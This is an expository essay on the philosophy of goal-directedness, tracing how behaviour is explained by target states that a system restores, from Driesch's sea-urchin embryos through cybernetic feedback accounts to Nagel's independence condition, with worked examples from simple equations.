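# Target states without intention: explaining what a system does by the state it restores

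## What it means to explain behaviour by a target state

Some explanations of behaviour name the outcome the behaviour leads to. A bacterium swimming in a dish, with sugar seeping in from one edge, changes direction many times and ends up near the sugar. A student walking to a lecture finds her usual street closed, goes round by the canal and is in her seat at nine. A biologist would explain the bacterium's movements by mentioning the sugar, and the student's flatmate would explain hers by mentioning the lecture. Both explanations treat the movements as ways of reaching the outcome. Philosophers call such explanations teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal.

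The student knows that there is a lecture and wants to hear it, but we have no good grounds for attributing similar knowledge or desires to the bacterium. Yet when one route is blocked, both often reach the same end state by another. We can describe this pattern using the idea of a target state, which is a state, or a small set of states, that a system tends to reach and to restore after being pushed away from it. The term does not imply that the system is aware of the state or wants it.

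### Three things called "purpose"

The everyday word "purpose" has at least three meanings, which makes it a poor place to start. It can mean an intention, a mental state that represents an outcome and commits its holder to bringing it about, as the student's does. It can mean the function of a part, or what the part is for. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) gives the standard examples: the eye for seeing, the hand for grasping, and the bird's wing for flying. It can also mean the directedness of a whole system's behaviour, as when the bacterium keeps ending up near the sugar. Target states belong to directedness, which is the subject from here on.

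In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) distinguishes function from goal-directedness, which are easily confused. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not a process and so have nothing to arrive at. When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two often coincide, as when a bird dances to attract a mate, but they can differ. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 described freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. Experiments with lamps can establish that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, so that is the goal. Wright thought the function was to maintain a steady supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha suspects that Wright had the biology wrong and that the real benefit is something like avoiding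 predators, but the distinction holds either way, because moving a lamp can show which condition the animals restore without showing how restoring it has benefited them.

Intention is also distinct from directedness. The bacterium's behaviour is directed without any intention, and people sometimes intend a goal but show very little directedness towards it. As Okasha points out, they pursue a goal fleetingly, change it, or give up.

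In research on animal minds, "goal-directed" usually means that the behaviour comes from a mental representation of the goal. Okasha describes a test of this that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson set out in 2001. An experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for a reward and then, by conditioning, makes the reward worthless to the rat. If the rat goes on pressing, Dickinson classes the pressing as habit. An insect that flies toward light by hardwired instinct is not goal-directed in this strict sense, though the biologists and philosophers of the mid-twentieth century would have said it was. The usage that fits target states is their broader one, in which behaviour is goal-directed if it persists toward a target after disturbance and can reach the same target by different routes, whether or not a mind is involved.

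### States and perturbations

Much of the vocabulary for stating this precisely comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In his usage, a system is a small set of variables that an observer picks out from the endlessly many that a real thing has. The state of the system at a given instant is the set of values those variables have. Principia Cybernetica Web's *STATE* gives this strict definition and also a looser one from Ashby, useful when no numbers are available, in which a state is any well-defined condition that an observer can recognise if it occurs again. The state space is the set of all the states the system could be in, given the variables chosen.

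Two variables might be enough to describe the bacterium: its distance from the left edge of the dish and its distance from the near edge. Its state is then a pair of numbers, its state space is the floor of the dish, and a swim is a line across that floor. If the observer adds the bacterium's energy reserves as a third variable, the state space becomes three-dimensional. The observer's choice of variables therefore matters a good deal.

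Ashby (1947) turned this picture into a procedure. An experimenter sets the system at an arbitrary configuration, releases it, records its path through the space, and repeats this from other starting points. Ashby called the collected paths the field of the system, and he was mainly interested in systems whose field stays constant over time. A bacterium's swims from the same spot will differ, which is one reason for saying that a system *tends* to reach its target. But we can still map the tracks and see whether most of them lead to the sugar.

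A perturbation is anything that pushes a system off its course. Some perturbations are displacements, which change the system's state, as when someone uses a pipette to move the bacterium to the far side of the dish. Others are changes of conditions, which alter the system's surroundings or its parts, as when a street is closed or a walking animal loses a leg.

A case with a single variable shows what "restore" means. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a chapter reprinted from the marine biologist's 1945 book, describes the number of red cells in a mammal's blood. After a severe bleed, the bone marrow makes new cells until the number is back to normal. After a transfusion of surplus blood, scavenging cells destroy the excess. Opposite disturbances therefore start opposite processes that end at the same level. If a rabbit loses blood and quickly gets the same amount back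 by transfusion, neither process starts, because the experimenter has already supplied the end-state from outside.

On a minimal definition, a system has a target state if it tends to arrive at that state from many different starting states and after many different perturbations. Explaining the system's behaviour by its target state means saying that it behaves as it does because, in the present circumstances, doing so leads to that state. The definition of a target state does not specify how many perturbations are enough, and it seems to include the resting place of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

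### Why biologists distrusted such talk

For much of the twentieth century, biologists who explained behaviour by the end it served invited suspicion. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr collected the reasons in 1988. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) summarises them as four worries.

The first objection is that teleology tacitly assumes a life-force. The argument is that plain matter does not head for ends, so if organisms do, something must have been added to the matter. The second is that an event cannot cause what happened before it, and the bacterium reaches the sugar only after it swims. Most replies appeal to something already present in the system when the swimming starts. The third is that goals conflict with mechanism. If the chemistry of the cell accounts for every turn the bacterium makes, the end seems either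 to explain nothing or to compete with the chemistry as an explanation. The fourth is that talk of goals appears to attribute minds to things that have none.

Mayr's own wording differs a little from the encyclopedia's. Junger (1993), in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, copied out the relevant pages for an academic mailing list. The first objection there is that teleological statements commit science to theological or metaphysical doctrines that nobody can verify, which covers more than a life-force. Mayr presents the conflict with mechanism as something the critics believe. They think that accepting any explanation in biology that does not apply equally to lifeless things means rejecting physics and chemistry. In the encyclopedia's version, the conflict follows from the life-force and the backward causes, so removing those also resolves it. In Mayr's version it could remain, since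 a critic might still insist that biology use only the forms of explanation that physics uses.

Mayr was reporting these objections in order to reject them. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) goes through much the same list and calls each objection invalid, though he concedes that the charge of unverifiable metaphysics did hold against most vitalists, the biologists and philosophers who believed in a special principle of life. To answer the objection about minds, he treated "goal-directed" as strictly descriptive and kept "purpose" and "intention" out of his account of animals and plants, because they raise questions of psychology. Psychological words are hard to avoid, however. Russell also warned against reading conscious purpose into organic activity, but he still wrote of the organism's "striving" because, he argued, there were only psychological words for it.

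The encyclopedia adds a fifth complaint, that teleological claims cannot be tested. This is probably the most pressing one for a purely behavioural account, because giving up minds and life-forces does not answer it. If an observer waits to see whether the bacterium reaches the sugar or drifts to the opposite edge, and then calls that place its goal, the claim excludes no outcome. To make a testable claim, the observer has to name the state beforehand and say which disturbances the system will recover from. The claim about red cells can be tested, because it would have counted against the claim if the marrow had stayed idle after the bleed or had gone on making cells after the transfusion.

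### From Plato's craftsman to Driesch's embryos

The dispute over whether ends need a mind behind them goes back to Plato and Aristotle. In Plato's *Timaeus* a divine craftsman models the universe and its living things on eternal Forms, so the good toward which a creature tends lies outside the creature, and a mind set it there. Aristotle placed ends within nature. He held that an embryo develops toward the adult because of a principle of change in the organism itself, and that no one need have planned this development. Later readers often blended the two views. Mayr, following the philosopher Marjorie Grene, blames Christian thought for attaching a cosmic purpose to Aristotle, whose *telos* had nothing to do with human or divine plans.

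The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Immanuel Kant as arguing, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), that humans cannot help understanding living things as if they were purposive, but that this purposiveness is only apparent and comes from the limits of our own faculties. He also held that mechanical explanation falls short for things that grow and reproduce. Mayr thinks Kant adopted teleology only provisionally, because the biology of the 1790s was too primitive to do better. Better biology would therefore remove the need for teleology on Mayr's reading, but not on the encyclopedia's.

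Okasha has revived the suspicion about the observer in a modern form. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its native stream in quite different ways, and understanding one of these processes doesn't help explain the others. Psychologists also report that people see purpose where there is none from an early age. Okasha suggests that these processes may be united only by striking us in the same way. A defender of target states can correctly reply that the rabbit's blood count returns to normal whether or not anyone is watching, but this shows only that the return is real and leaves open whether all the systems that return have anything deeper in common.

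Charles Darwin replaced a theological teleology with a scientific one, as Ayala put it. Natural selection explains, without a designer, how organisms came to have parts so well fitted to their uses. Mayr insisted that selection itself has no goal. But explaining where an embryo's equipment came from does not explain what it means for the embryo to be heading toward a particular form, and the last serious arguments for a life-force were about embryos.

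In 1888 the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle. The surviving cell grew into half an embryo, and Roux concluded that the early embryo is a mosaic whose pieces already have fixed fates. Hans Driesch agreed with him and set out in 1891 to confirm the result on sea urchins. Kearl describes the procedure in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*. Driesch put about a hundred two-celled embryos in a little sea water and shook them hard for some five minutes, which separated only about ten cells per batch. If he shook too early, the embryos came out misshapen, and if he shook too late, the next division had begun. He collected about fifty separated cells, and thirty survived the first divisions. At first they divided just as half an embryo would, as they should have if Roux was right. Driesch went to bed expecting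 half-larvae, but the cells formed whole larvae that were smaller than usual.

Driesch then disturbed development in other ways. When he pressed the eggs between glass plates, they divided into flat sheets in which the cells had the wrong neighbours, but normal larvae still developed. In terms of target states, he had made large perturbations and the system had reached its usual end by an unusual route. Kearl reports that Jesse Francis McClendon obtained the same result with frogs in 1910 by separating the cells, which suggests that Roux's half-embryos had come from leaving the dead cell in place. Later work, however, found that the ability to make up for a loss varies between species and conditions.

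Driesch thought he had proved that a non-physical agent directs development. He named it entelechy, a word he borrowed from Aristotle. He defined a machine as any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a typical result. If a machine builds the larva, he argued, then every piece of the early embryo that can form a whole larva must contain the whole machine. But an experimenter can cut such pieces almost anywhere and in many sizes, so the possible pieces overlap. The same bit of material would then have to be a different component in each of many machines. Driesch thought no machine could remain whole when cut up in this way.

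Driesch argued by elimination, so his argument depends on having considered every candidate. He showed that a plan laid out across the embryo, like the works of a clock, could not survive his cuts. He did not rule out a process in which every cell has the same equipment and responds to where it lies among the others. He came close to this idea himself when he wrote that the fate of a cell is a function of its position in the whole, and embryologists later pursued it with gradients and chemical signals. Mayr made a more basic objection in the passages that Junger copied, where he remarks that calling an unknown factor entelechy replaces one unknown with another. But the experiments were sound, and anyone who rejected the entelechy still had to describe the embryo's ability to make a whole larva after being cut in two.

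Many philosophers preferred to abandon the whole subject. Wright, in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, recalls that the dispute over vitalism left empiricists with an "almost paranoid suspicion" of teleological concepts. As late as 1945, Russell denied both that directedness was conscious purpose and that any mechanism could account for it. Two years earlier, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues had proposed that purpose, in animals and machines alike, was simply behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the target drives action that reduces the gap. Their proposal, and the behavioural accounts that philosophers developed after it, addressed the question raised by Driesch's embryos of whether one can describe the appearance of purpose without a mind or a life-force.

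## Defining a target state by behaviour alone

To define a target state without appealing to minds or life-forces, we can refer only to states and what follows them. Bedau gives a simple example in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A mammal's blood is about 90 per cent water. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, its muscles change how fast they release water into it, and the level returns to about 90 per cent.

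The observer first chooses the variables, and here one is enough, the percentage of water in the blood. The observer then names a target set, T, which might be a narrow band around 90 per cent, since the level is never constant. The next choice is a basin, B, the set of starting states from which the system is supposed to reach T. B has to contain T and be larger than it, because otherwise anything that merely stays as it is would qualify. Finally, the observer names a range of perturbations, D, which for the blood would include a long drink and an afternoon's sweating but not the loss of both kidneys.

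A system has the target state T, relative to its variables, a set of states B and a set of perturbations D, if it tends to T from any state in B and under any perturbation in D.

This definition leaves out what T is good for, what the system is made of and how it returns to T. The word "tends" allows for inexact returns. As Bedau notes, a system may oscillate around its goal, or keep getting closer without reaching it. The claim also needs a time limit, even an unstated one, because no animal regulates its blood for ever.

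### An equation with two targets

The definition becomes exact when an equation fixes everything the system does. Suppose there is one variable, x, and its rate of change is

dx/dt = x − x³

The variable stops changing where x − x³ equals zero, at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1, x is larger than its cube, so the rate is positive and x rises toward 1. Above 1, the cube is larger, so x falls toward 1. By symmetry, any negative x moves toward −1. At exactly 0 the variable would stay put, but any disturbance, however small, would send it toward −1 or 1, so 0 is a resting point but not a target.

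Suppose x has settled at 1 and someone pushes it down to 0.3. The rate there is 0.3 − 0.027, or 0.273, so x climbs back toward 1. If the push takes x to −0.2 instead, the rate is −0.2 + 0.008, or −0.192, and x falls until it settles at −1. For the target 1, B is the set of all positive numbers, and D can include upward pushes of any size but only downward pushes smaller than 1. The state −1 is a second target, with the negative numbers as its basin.

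### A claim about what would happen

In real cases we rarely have the equation. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the example of a falcon that, wherever it is placed in a field, heads toward any nearby prey and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way. Tugby requires this adjustment only for disturbances "within a certain range", which corresponds to D here.

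These are claims about what the falcon would do, and a single catch is weak evidence for them, since the flight of a roof tile in a storm also has one start, one path and one end. Someone who only saw x go from 0.3 to 1 could not tell whether it would also have come down to 1 from 2. To find out, the observer has to follow Ashby's procedure and try other starting points, or block the system's usual route. Even a long series of trials covers only a few of the states in B, so the claim goes beyond what was observed unless we know how the system works. We do know this for the equation, so a little algebra can establish the claim for every positive starting value.

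Stating the claim in terms of what would happen also allows for targets that a system never reaches. A falcon in an empty field catches nothing, but it would go after a vole if there were one. Tugby reports that critics raised this point against accounts based on observed successes. The definition still excludes a machine whose corrections are so violent that it would overshoot every time. Such a machine has no target within that range, even if its builder meant it to have one. Tugby doubts that claims about what would happen are enough on their own. He argues that the most obvious formulations either face counterexamples or become empty, and that philosophers had the same trouble when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen to a glass if someone struck it.

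### Russell's marks and Sommerhoff's correlation

Russell arrived at most of the definition by collecting cases. He listed five marks of directive activity. First, action stops when the organism reaches the goal. Second, action usually continues if the organism has not reached it. Third, the organism may change its methods, or use one more when another fails. Fourth, it can reach the same goal from different starting points and in different ways. Fifth, conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

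One example is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. The zoologist Herbert Jennings directed a stream of coloured particles at it. At first the animal swallowed some of them, and then it bent away. When bending didn't end the contact, it briefly reversed the beating of its hairs, which drove the water off, and repeated this two or three times. Next it contracted into its tube for about half a minute, came out, met the particles and contracted again, repeating this for ten or fifteen minutes. Finally it broke its attachment and swam off to make a tube elsewhere. The order varied, and sometimes it reversed the current before bending. The movements have little in common, but each can end contact with the particles.

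A system can also persist without changing its method. A northern flicker, a woodpecker that usually lays between five and nine eggs, laid 71 in 73 days when someone removed an egg each day and left one in the nest.

Russell's fourth mark corresponds to a large basin. A newt that loses the lens of its eye grows another from the upper edge of the iris, which plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo. His dung beetles show the limits of D. They roll their balls mainly with their long hind legs. A beetle that loses its hind legs manages with its middle legs and the stumps, and if it loses the middle legs as well, it pushes with the tip of its abdomen. But a beetle that has lost only its fore legs is helpless. To state D for a dung beetle, one has to specify which legs it can lose, not just how many.

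The definition leaves out the first mark, that action stops once the target state is reached. A rat stops eating when it has eaten enough, but the processes that keep its temperature steady only slow down when the temperature is right. Requiring action to stop would exclude many of the cases Russell cared about, and he said that his rules hold normally, not always.

He drew a stronger conclusion from the fourth and fifth marks. If organisms reach the same end from quite different beginnings, he thought, it is difficult to see how the beginnings could completely determine what they do, so the end must somehow help determine it. This does not follow, because many beginnings can lead to one end without the end having any influence. In the two-target equation, x reaches 1 from 0.3 and also from 2, and in each case the starting value and the equation fix every step.

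Sommerhoff (1950), in *Analytical biology*, tried to give biologists an exact concept, which he called directive correlation, for the way an animal's behaviour fits its circumstances. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) recounts an example from his later work that shows how the concept's parts relate. An experimenter lets a rat learn the way through a maze to some food, then floods the maze and drops the rat in at the entrance. The rat swims to the food. It cannot be repeating the muscle movements it practised, because it practised walking.

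Sommerhoff's scheme has four parts. The first is an earlier circumstance that affects both the animal and its surroundings, in this case whether the experimenter has let in the water. He called this the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common". The second is the state of the surroundings when the rat acts, a dry or flooded corridor. The third is the response, walking or swimming. The fourth is the goal, the rat's being at the food a little later. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings if a change in the coenetic variable would change both in such a way that together they still lead to the goal. The rat reaches the food by walking if the corridor is dry and by swimming if it is deeply flooded, but neither response would work in the other condition.

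Russell described animals varying their methods, but an animal could do that at random. Sommerhoff's account also requires the variations to match variations in the surroundings, and the match has to hold for circumstances that might have arisen as well as for the one that did. A single run shows only one matched pair. The account also avoids backward causation, because the water at the entrance coordinates the swimming with the flood, and it comes before both the swim and the food. However, the observer must be able to separate the response from the surroundings, which is easy with a rat in a maze and harder with an embryo, where each cell is part of the surroundings of the others.

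### Braithwaite's chains

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite did without that separation in 1947 and again in 1953. He considered the chain of causes that runs from a system's starting state, through whatever conditions it meets, to an outcome. He called behaviour plastic toward a goal when a variety of such chains end in that goal. Each chain is ordinary cause and effect, and no single chain can be plastic because plasticity consists in the variety of chains.

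Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, builds on Braithwaite's idea with another rat in a maze, with food at the centre. If the rat can smell the food and every entrance connects to the centre, it gets there from any of them. If it reached the food from one entrance and only scratched its ear at the others, we would not call its behaviour directed at the food. Kodaj adds persistence, which he takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel and which means that the rat should also find a way round when someone blocks a passage. A rat might reach the food from every entrance, and so be plastic in Braithwaite's sense, but still give up at the first blocked passage.

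One could also treat the rat facing the new barrier as starting from a different state, and persistence would then just be plasticity. Whether the two are distinct depends on what counts as part of the state. The same issue came up decades later in a discussion of computers.

### Is the clause about perturbations redundant?

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) argues that a computer solving a mathematical problem and a team of people building a house both tend toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continue to do so despite perturbations. For example, if someone takes down a wall during the night, the builders put it up again the next day. Flint does not separate the part of a system that acts from the part it acts on. A tree cut down to the base of its trunk can grow a new trunk, and he thinks it makes no sense to ask which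 part of the tree is doing the steering.

Flint compares the sizes of the target set and the basin to exclude a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle. The target is the set of states in which the water is inside, and the basin is the same set, because a molecule that has escaped does not tend to return. He also excludes a satellite, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it does not go back to the old one.

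Flint's computer program finds the square root of two by starting from a guess, x, and repeatedly moving it a small step downhill on the curve (x² − 2)². Most programs fail or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites a central variable while they are running. This one carries on from the new guess and, according to Flint, still ends at the square root of two. He takes its basin to be every number the computer can store, which is too broad. The downhill direction is 8x − 4x³, which is the two-target equation in different units, so a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two. With the step size in his code, a guess of 100 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, and the numbers grow until the program fails. Neither problem damages the definition, but both show how easy it is to misjudge the basin of even a very short program.

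A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the clause about perturbations adds nothing, because a system that goes to T from everywhere in B will also do so after any perturbation that leaves it in B. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, which in mathematics is roughly a set of states that nearby states approach over time. Flint accepts that his concept is very close to this one, and researchers still use attractors in this way. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, for example, Barandiaran and Rama treat an animal's goals as transient attractors.

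The reader is right about displacements, because a push from 1 to 0.3 amounts to a fresh start at 0.3, which B already contains. But B does not show what happens when conditions change. Suppose a steady outside pull begins to act on x, changing the equation to dx/dt = x − x³ − 0.2. Even before x moves, the stable state shifts from 1 to about 0.88, and the dividing line between the basins shifts from 0 to about 0.21. A push to 0.1, which the system would have reversed before, now sends x to the negative side. If the pull is 0.5, the upper stable state disappears, and x ends up negative wherever it starts. The observer therefore needs D to specify how strong a pull the claim allows for, and needs T to be a band wide enough for 0.88 to count as a return.

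Whether x recovers also depends on the timing of the pushes. With no outside pull, a downward push of 0.6 takes x from 1 to 0.4, and x recovers. A second such push immediately afterwards takes x to −0.2, and it does not recover. If the second push comes 0.6 units of time later, x has climbed back above 0.6 and recovers again. The reader's rule still holds, since x fails to recover only when a push takes it out of the basin. But to predict the outcome, an observer needs to know how often the pushes come as well as their size.

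The reader could reply by treating the pull as a second variable. Every change of conditions would then be a displacement in a larger state space, and the clause would be redundant again. This fits Flint's own practice, because he wants the system to include everything relevant, down to the arrangement of its atoms. But the observer would then have to list the strengths of pull that belong in B, and this is the same list that D contained. Keeping the two lists separate is useful in practice because moving an animal and altering its surroundings are different experiments, and an animal may cope with one and not the other.

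### Relative to a description, but is it arbitrary?

Whether the two-target system restores its state depends on the size of the push and, just as much, on the variables used to describe the system. Suppose an observer records only the distance of x from zero. The push from 1 to −0.2 reduces this distance from 1 to 0.2, and the distance returns to 1 as x falls to −1. In this description the system has a single target and undoes the push, which it failed to do when described by x itself.

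Flint denies that balls rolling on a billiard table form a system of the right kind, because if someone nudges one, they come to rest in a different arrangement. That is true of their positions, but if the variables are the balls' speeds, the table reaches the same state every time, with all the speeds at zero.

A target depends on the chosen variables and range, but it is still a matter of fact. Two observers who agree on the variables and the range can settle any disagreement about x by calculation and any disagreement about the table by nudging a ball. Speed is relative in the same way, since a passenger can truly be at rest relative to the train while moving relative to the track.

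A more serious worry is that observers could pick a description to get the answer they want. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that we can make any causal process look plastic by describing its beginning or middle more finely than its end. Kodaj illustrates this with a defective rat that finds the food from only one starting state. If we change a single molecule in that state, we have a second starting state from which the rat succeeds. With enough such changes, we can get as many starting states as we like.

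Kodaj replies that we should describe the end in as much detail as the beginning. This seems right, because a more detailed description then multiplies the end states too, and so gives no reason to think that many beginnings have led to few ends. The equation meets this requirement. After 3.2 units of time, every value that started between 0.3 and 2 is within 0.01 of 1, and measuring more finely does not change that. But the requirement doesn't determine which variables to measure, and the two descriptions of the push to −0.2 are equally detailed.

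Describing a system completely, as Flint recommends, does not let us avoid choosing variables, because a closed system described completely has no targets. In classical mechanics, a set of exact states keeps the same volume as the system evolves (Liouville's theorem), so a large basin can never shrink into a small target set. When a system seems to narrow, the differences between its starting states have passed into the motions of molecules that nobody is tracking. Flint considers allowing an outside power supply, and an open system can narrow by passing those differences to its surroundings, but the description is then incomplete because it omits the surroundings.

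So a target always belongs to a partial description. Some partial descriptions are better than others, and the reasons can lie in the system itself. For example, the kidneys work faster or slower as the percentage of water in the blood changes, whether or not anyone measures it.

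## Telling regulation from mere settling

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back, swings to and fro and comes to rest at the bottom, and it does the same from any point below the rim. The bottom is a small target set and the rest of the inside is a large basin, so the marble has a target state under the definition. So does a pendulum hanging in a draughty room. Yet almost nobody would call either of them goal-directed. The overbreadth objection is that a definition based on return after a push includes things that plainly are not directed at anything.

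The objection that a system can settle into a state without aiming at it is older than cybernetics. Perry (1917), in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, considered a moving body that slows down and stops. He saw no more reason to say that the body moves for the sake of resting than for the sake of any other later moment. Rest does stand out from everything the body did before, because it differs in kind from even slow motion, but it comes about in the same way as the other moments.

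Nagel refused to count the marble as goal-directed, because nearly every process would then qualify and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Requiring that people take an interest in the state a system returns to would not exclude the marble, since someone might care where it stops. As Bedau points out, this requirement would also mean that a world without people contains no goal-directed systems and that organisms nobody has discovered have no goals.

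A third option is to accept that the marble has a target state in the minimal sense and look for a further condition that separates systems that regulate from those that merely settle. In a system that regulates, something changes in a way that cancels the disturbance.

### Control by error

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would extrapolate an aircraft's track to forecast where the aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but Wiener's idea that purpose is a matter of negative feedback came out of it. Engineers had long built machines on this principle, but applying it to animals and people was new.

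*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) presented the idea as a classification of behaviour. The method was supposed to ignore what an object is made of and how its parts fit together. The observer records only the changes the object produces in its surroundings (its output) and how they depend on outside events that modify the object (its input).

The scheme first divides behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside the object, as with a soaring bird. This excludes the marble, because the push supplied all the energy for the roll back. But it also excludes a bird that soars home on rising air. And an oil heater left on full in a shed counts as active, even though the shed just settles at its final temperature,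 as the marble settles at the bottom of the bowl.

Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which Rosenblueth and colleagues define as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A roulette wheel does not qualify, because its makers designed it to be random. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move toward a final condition. A gun does not qualify either, since someone can deliberately fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies, because reaching the goal is part of how it works.

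They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they support the idea of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. When we decide to drink from a glass, we choose to drink, but we don't choose the sequence of muscle contractions that brings the glass to the mouth. This may well be true, but we know it from our awareness of our own choices, not from observing behaviour.

Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that a nerve signal from the eye probably could not reach the muscles in time to alter the strike, so there is no feedback during it. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The paper explains that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time, and the snake does see the frog before striking. In terms of target states, the strike is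 plastic, because the snake can hit frogs in many positions, but not persistent, because a frog that jumps late enough escapes.

Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs toward where the mouse will be. To hit a moving target with a stone, the thrower has to predict both the target's path and the stone's. These distinctions rank ways of pursuing a goal, but do not help decide whether the marble is pursuing one.

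The distinction between positive and negative feedback might help here. In positive feedback, part of a device's output is added to its input, as in some electrical amplifiers. In negative feedback, the object's distance from the goal controls what it does next. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of control devices, explains negative feedback with the cistern of a flush toilet. When the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. The incoming water lifts the float, which shuts the valve again. The level recovers even if a brief press of the lever lets out only some of the water. The water level and the float each affect the other.

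Negative feedback can also fail to reach the goal. Suppose a torpedo is heading 10 degrees to the left of its target and corrects its course once a second. If each correction is half the error, the torpedo is 5 degrees off after one second and 2.5 after two. If each correction is one and a half times the error, the torpedo swings past the target every time, but by less and less. If each correction is 2.2 times the error, the torpedo is 12 degrees off to the right, then 14.4 to the left, then more than 17 to the right, and it misses.

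Delay can do the same damage as excessive strength. A late correction may arrive when the torpedo is already swinging back, and then it adds to the swing. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this as badly damped feedback becoming positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. They compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, lifting a glass of water. The patient's hand is steady at rest, but it swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in such movements.

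So a system can have negative feedback and not reach its goal, and the marble reaches the bottom of the bowl with no sensor or signal. This is awkward for a paper whose stated method leaves out internal organisation. An observer can tell from behaviour alone whether a moving light keeps affecting a machine during its run. It is harder to show from behaviour that the machine's *error* controls it, because the marble's motion also depends on how far it is from its final state. The further up the side it is, the harder gravity pulls it back.

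### Taylor's objections and the reply

Seven years later, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every step of the paper. He noted that the paper defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, so a still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also complained that it never explains "correlation", and took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. If the word means only that, the resting marble is correlated with the bottom of the bowl.

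He restated negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it indirectly and opposing whatever it is doing. The marble nearly fits this definition too, because as it climbs it reaches steeper parts of the bowl, which oppose the climb. Only the word "indirectly" could exclude it. He also imagined a torpedo pulled into a ship by a rope attached to its nose, which straightens its course whenever a wave pushes it aside. This torpedo can be classed as passive under the 1943 scheme because the rope supplies the energy, but that reply has nothing to do with feedback.

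Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to accept little in their earlier paper. Their most memorable argument, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, concerns a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a human driver.

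Whether a driver or the controls steer the car makes no difference to the analysis of its behaviour, provided that the two cars would respond alike to everything the man might do. But the argument doesn't show that such an analysis captures what we mean by the driver's purpose. In a rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose by belief and desire, which the driver has and the controls presumably lack. The dispute is partly about whether to use the word "purpose" for the pattern of behaviour or for the belief and desire. An account of target states can agree with Taylor about the driver's intention and still treat the two cars alike. But it must answer another of his worries, that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

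### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel looked for the missing condition in how a system's parts affect one another. In his 1961 account, the observer names a state of the whole system and the variables that state depends on. In the earlier example of the blood's water level, suppose the muscles release more water. This is a primary change, which would take the blood out of the state if nothing else changed. The kidneys then remove more water, a compensating change that brings the blood back.

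Nagel also required the variables to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one is compatible with any simultaneous value of the others. No law of nature determines how fast the kidneys must work when the muscles release water at a certain rate. The marble fails this requirement because, in a given bowl, its position fixes the force on it. When someone pushes it up the side, the force changes and opposes the displacement. But the marble cannot be two centimetres up the side and have the force it would have at the bottom. Okasha says the requirement is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law.

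"Independent" here has to mean that no *known* law connects the variables. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel accepted this and regarded it as an honest admission about the state of science. A system can therefore stop counting as goal-directed when physicists discover a law that connects its variables. Nagel had described such a case in 1961. Before Newton, many people thought that bodies fall and smoke rises in order to reach their natural places, and they counted both as goal-directed. He left open whether today's distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis in how the systems are organised.

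Bedau argues that the condition fails however one reads it. If it requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system, it excludes an ideal pendulum but admits one that hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature. Most real pendulums have some such complication. If it requires at least two independent restoring forces, it admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. If it requires the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other, it excludes Nagel's own example, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

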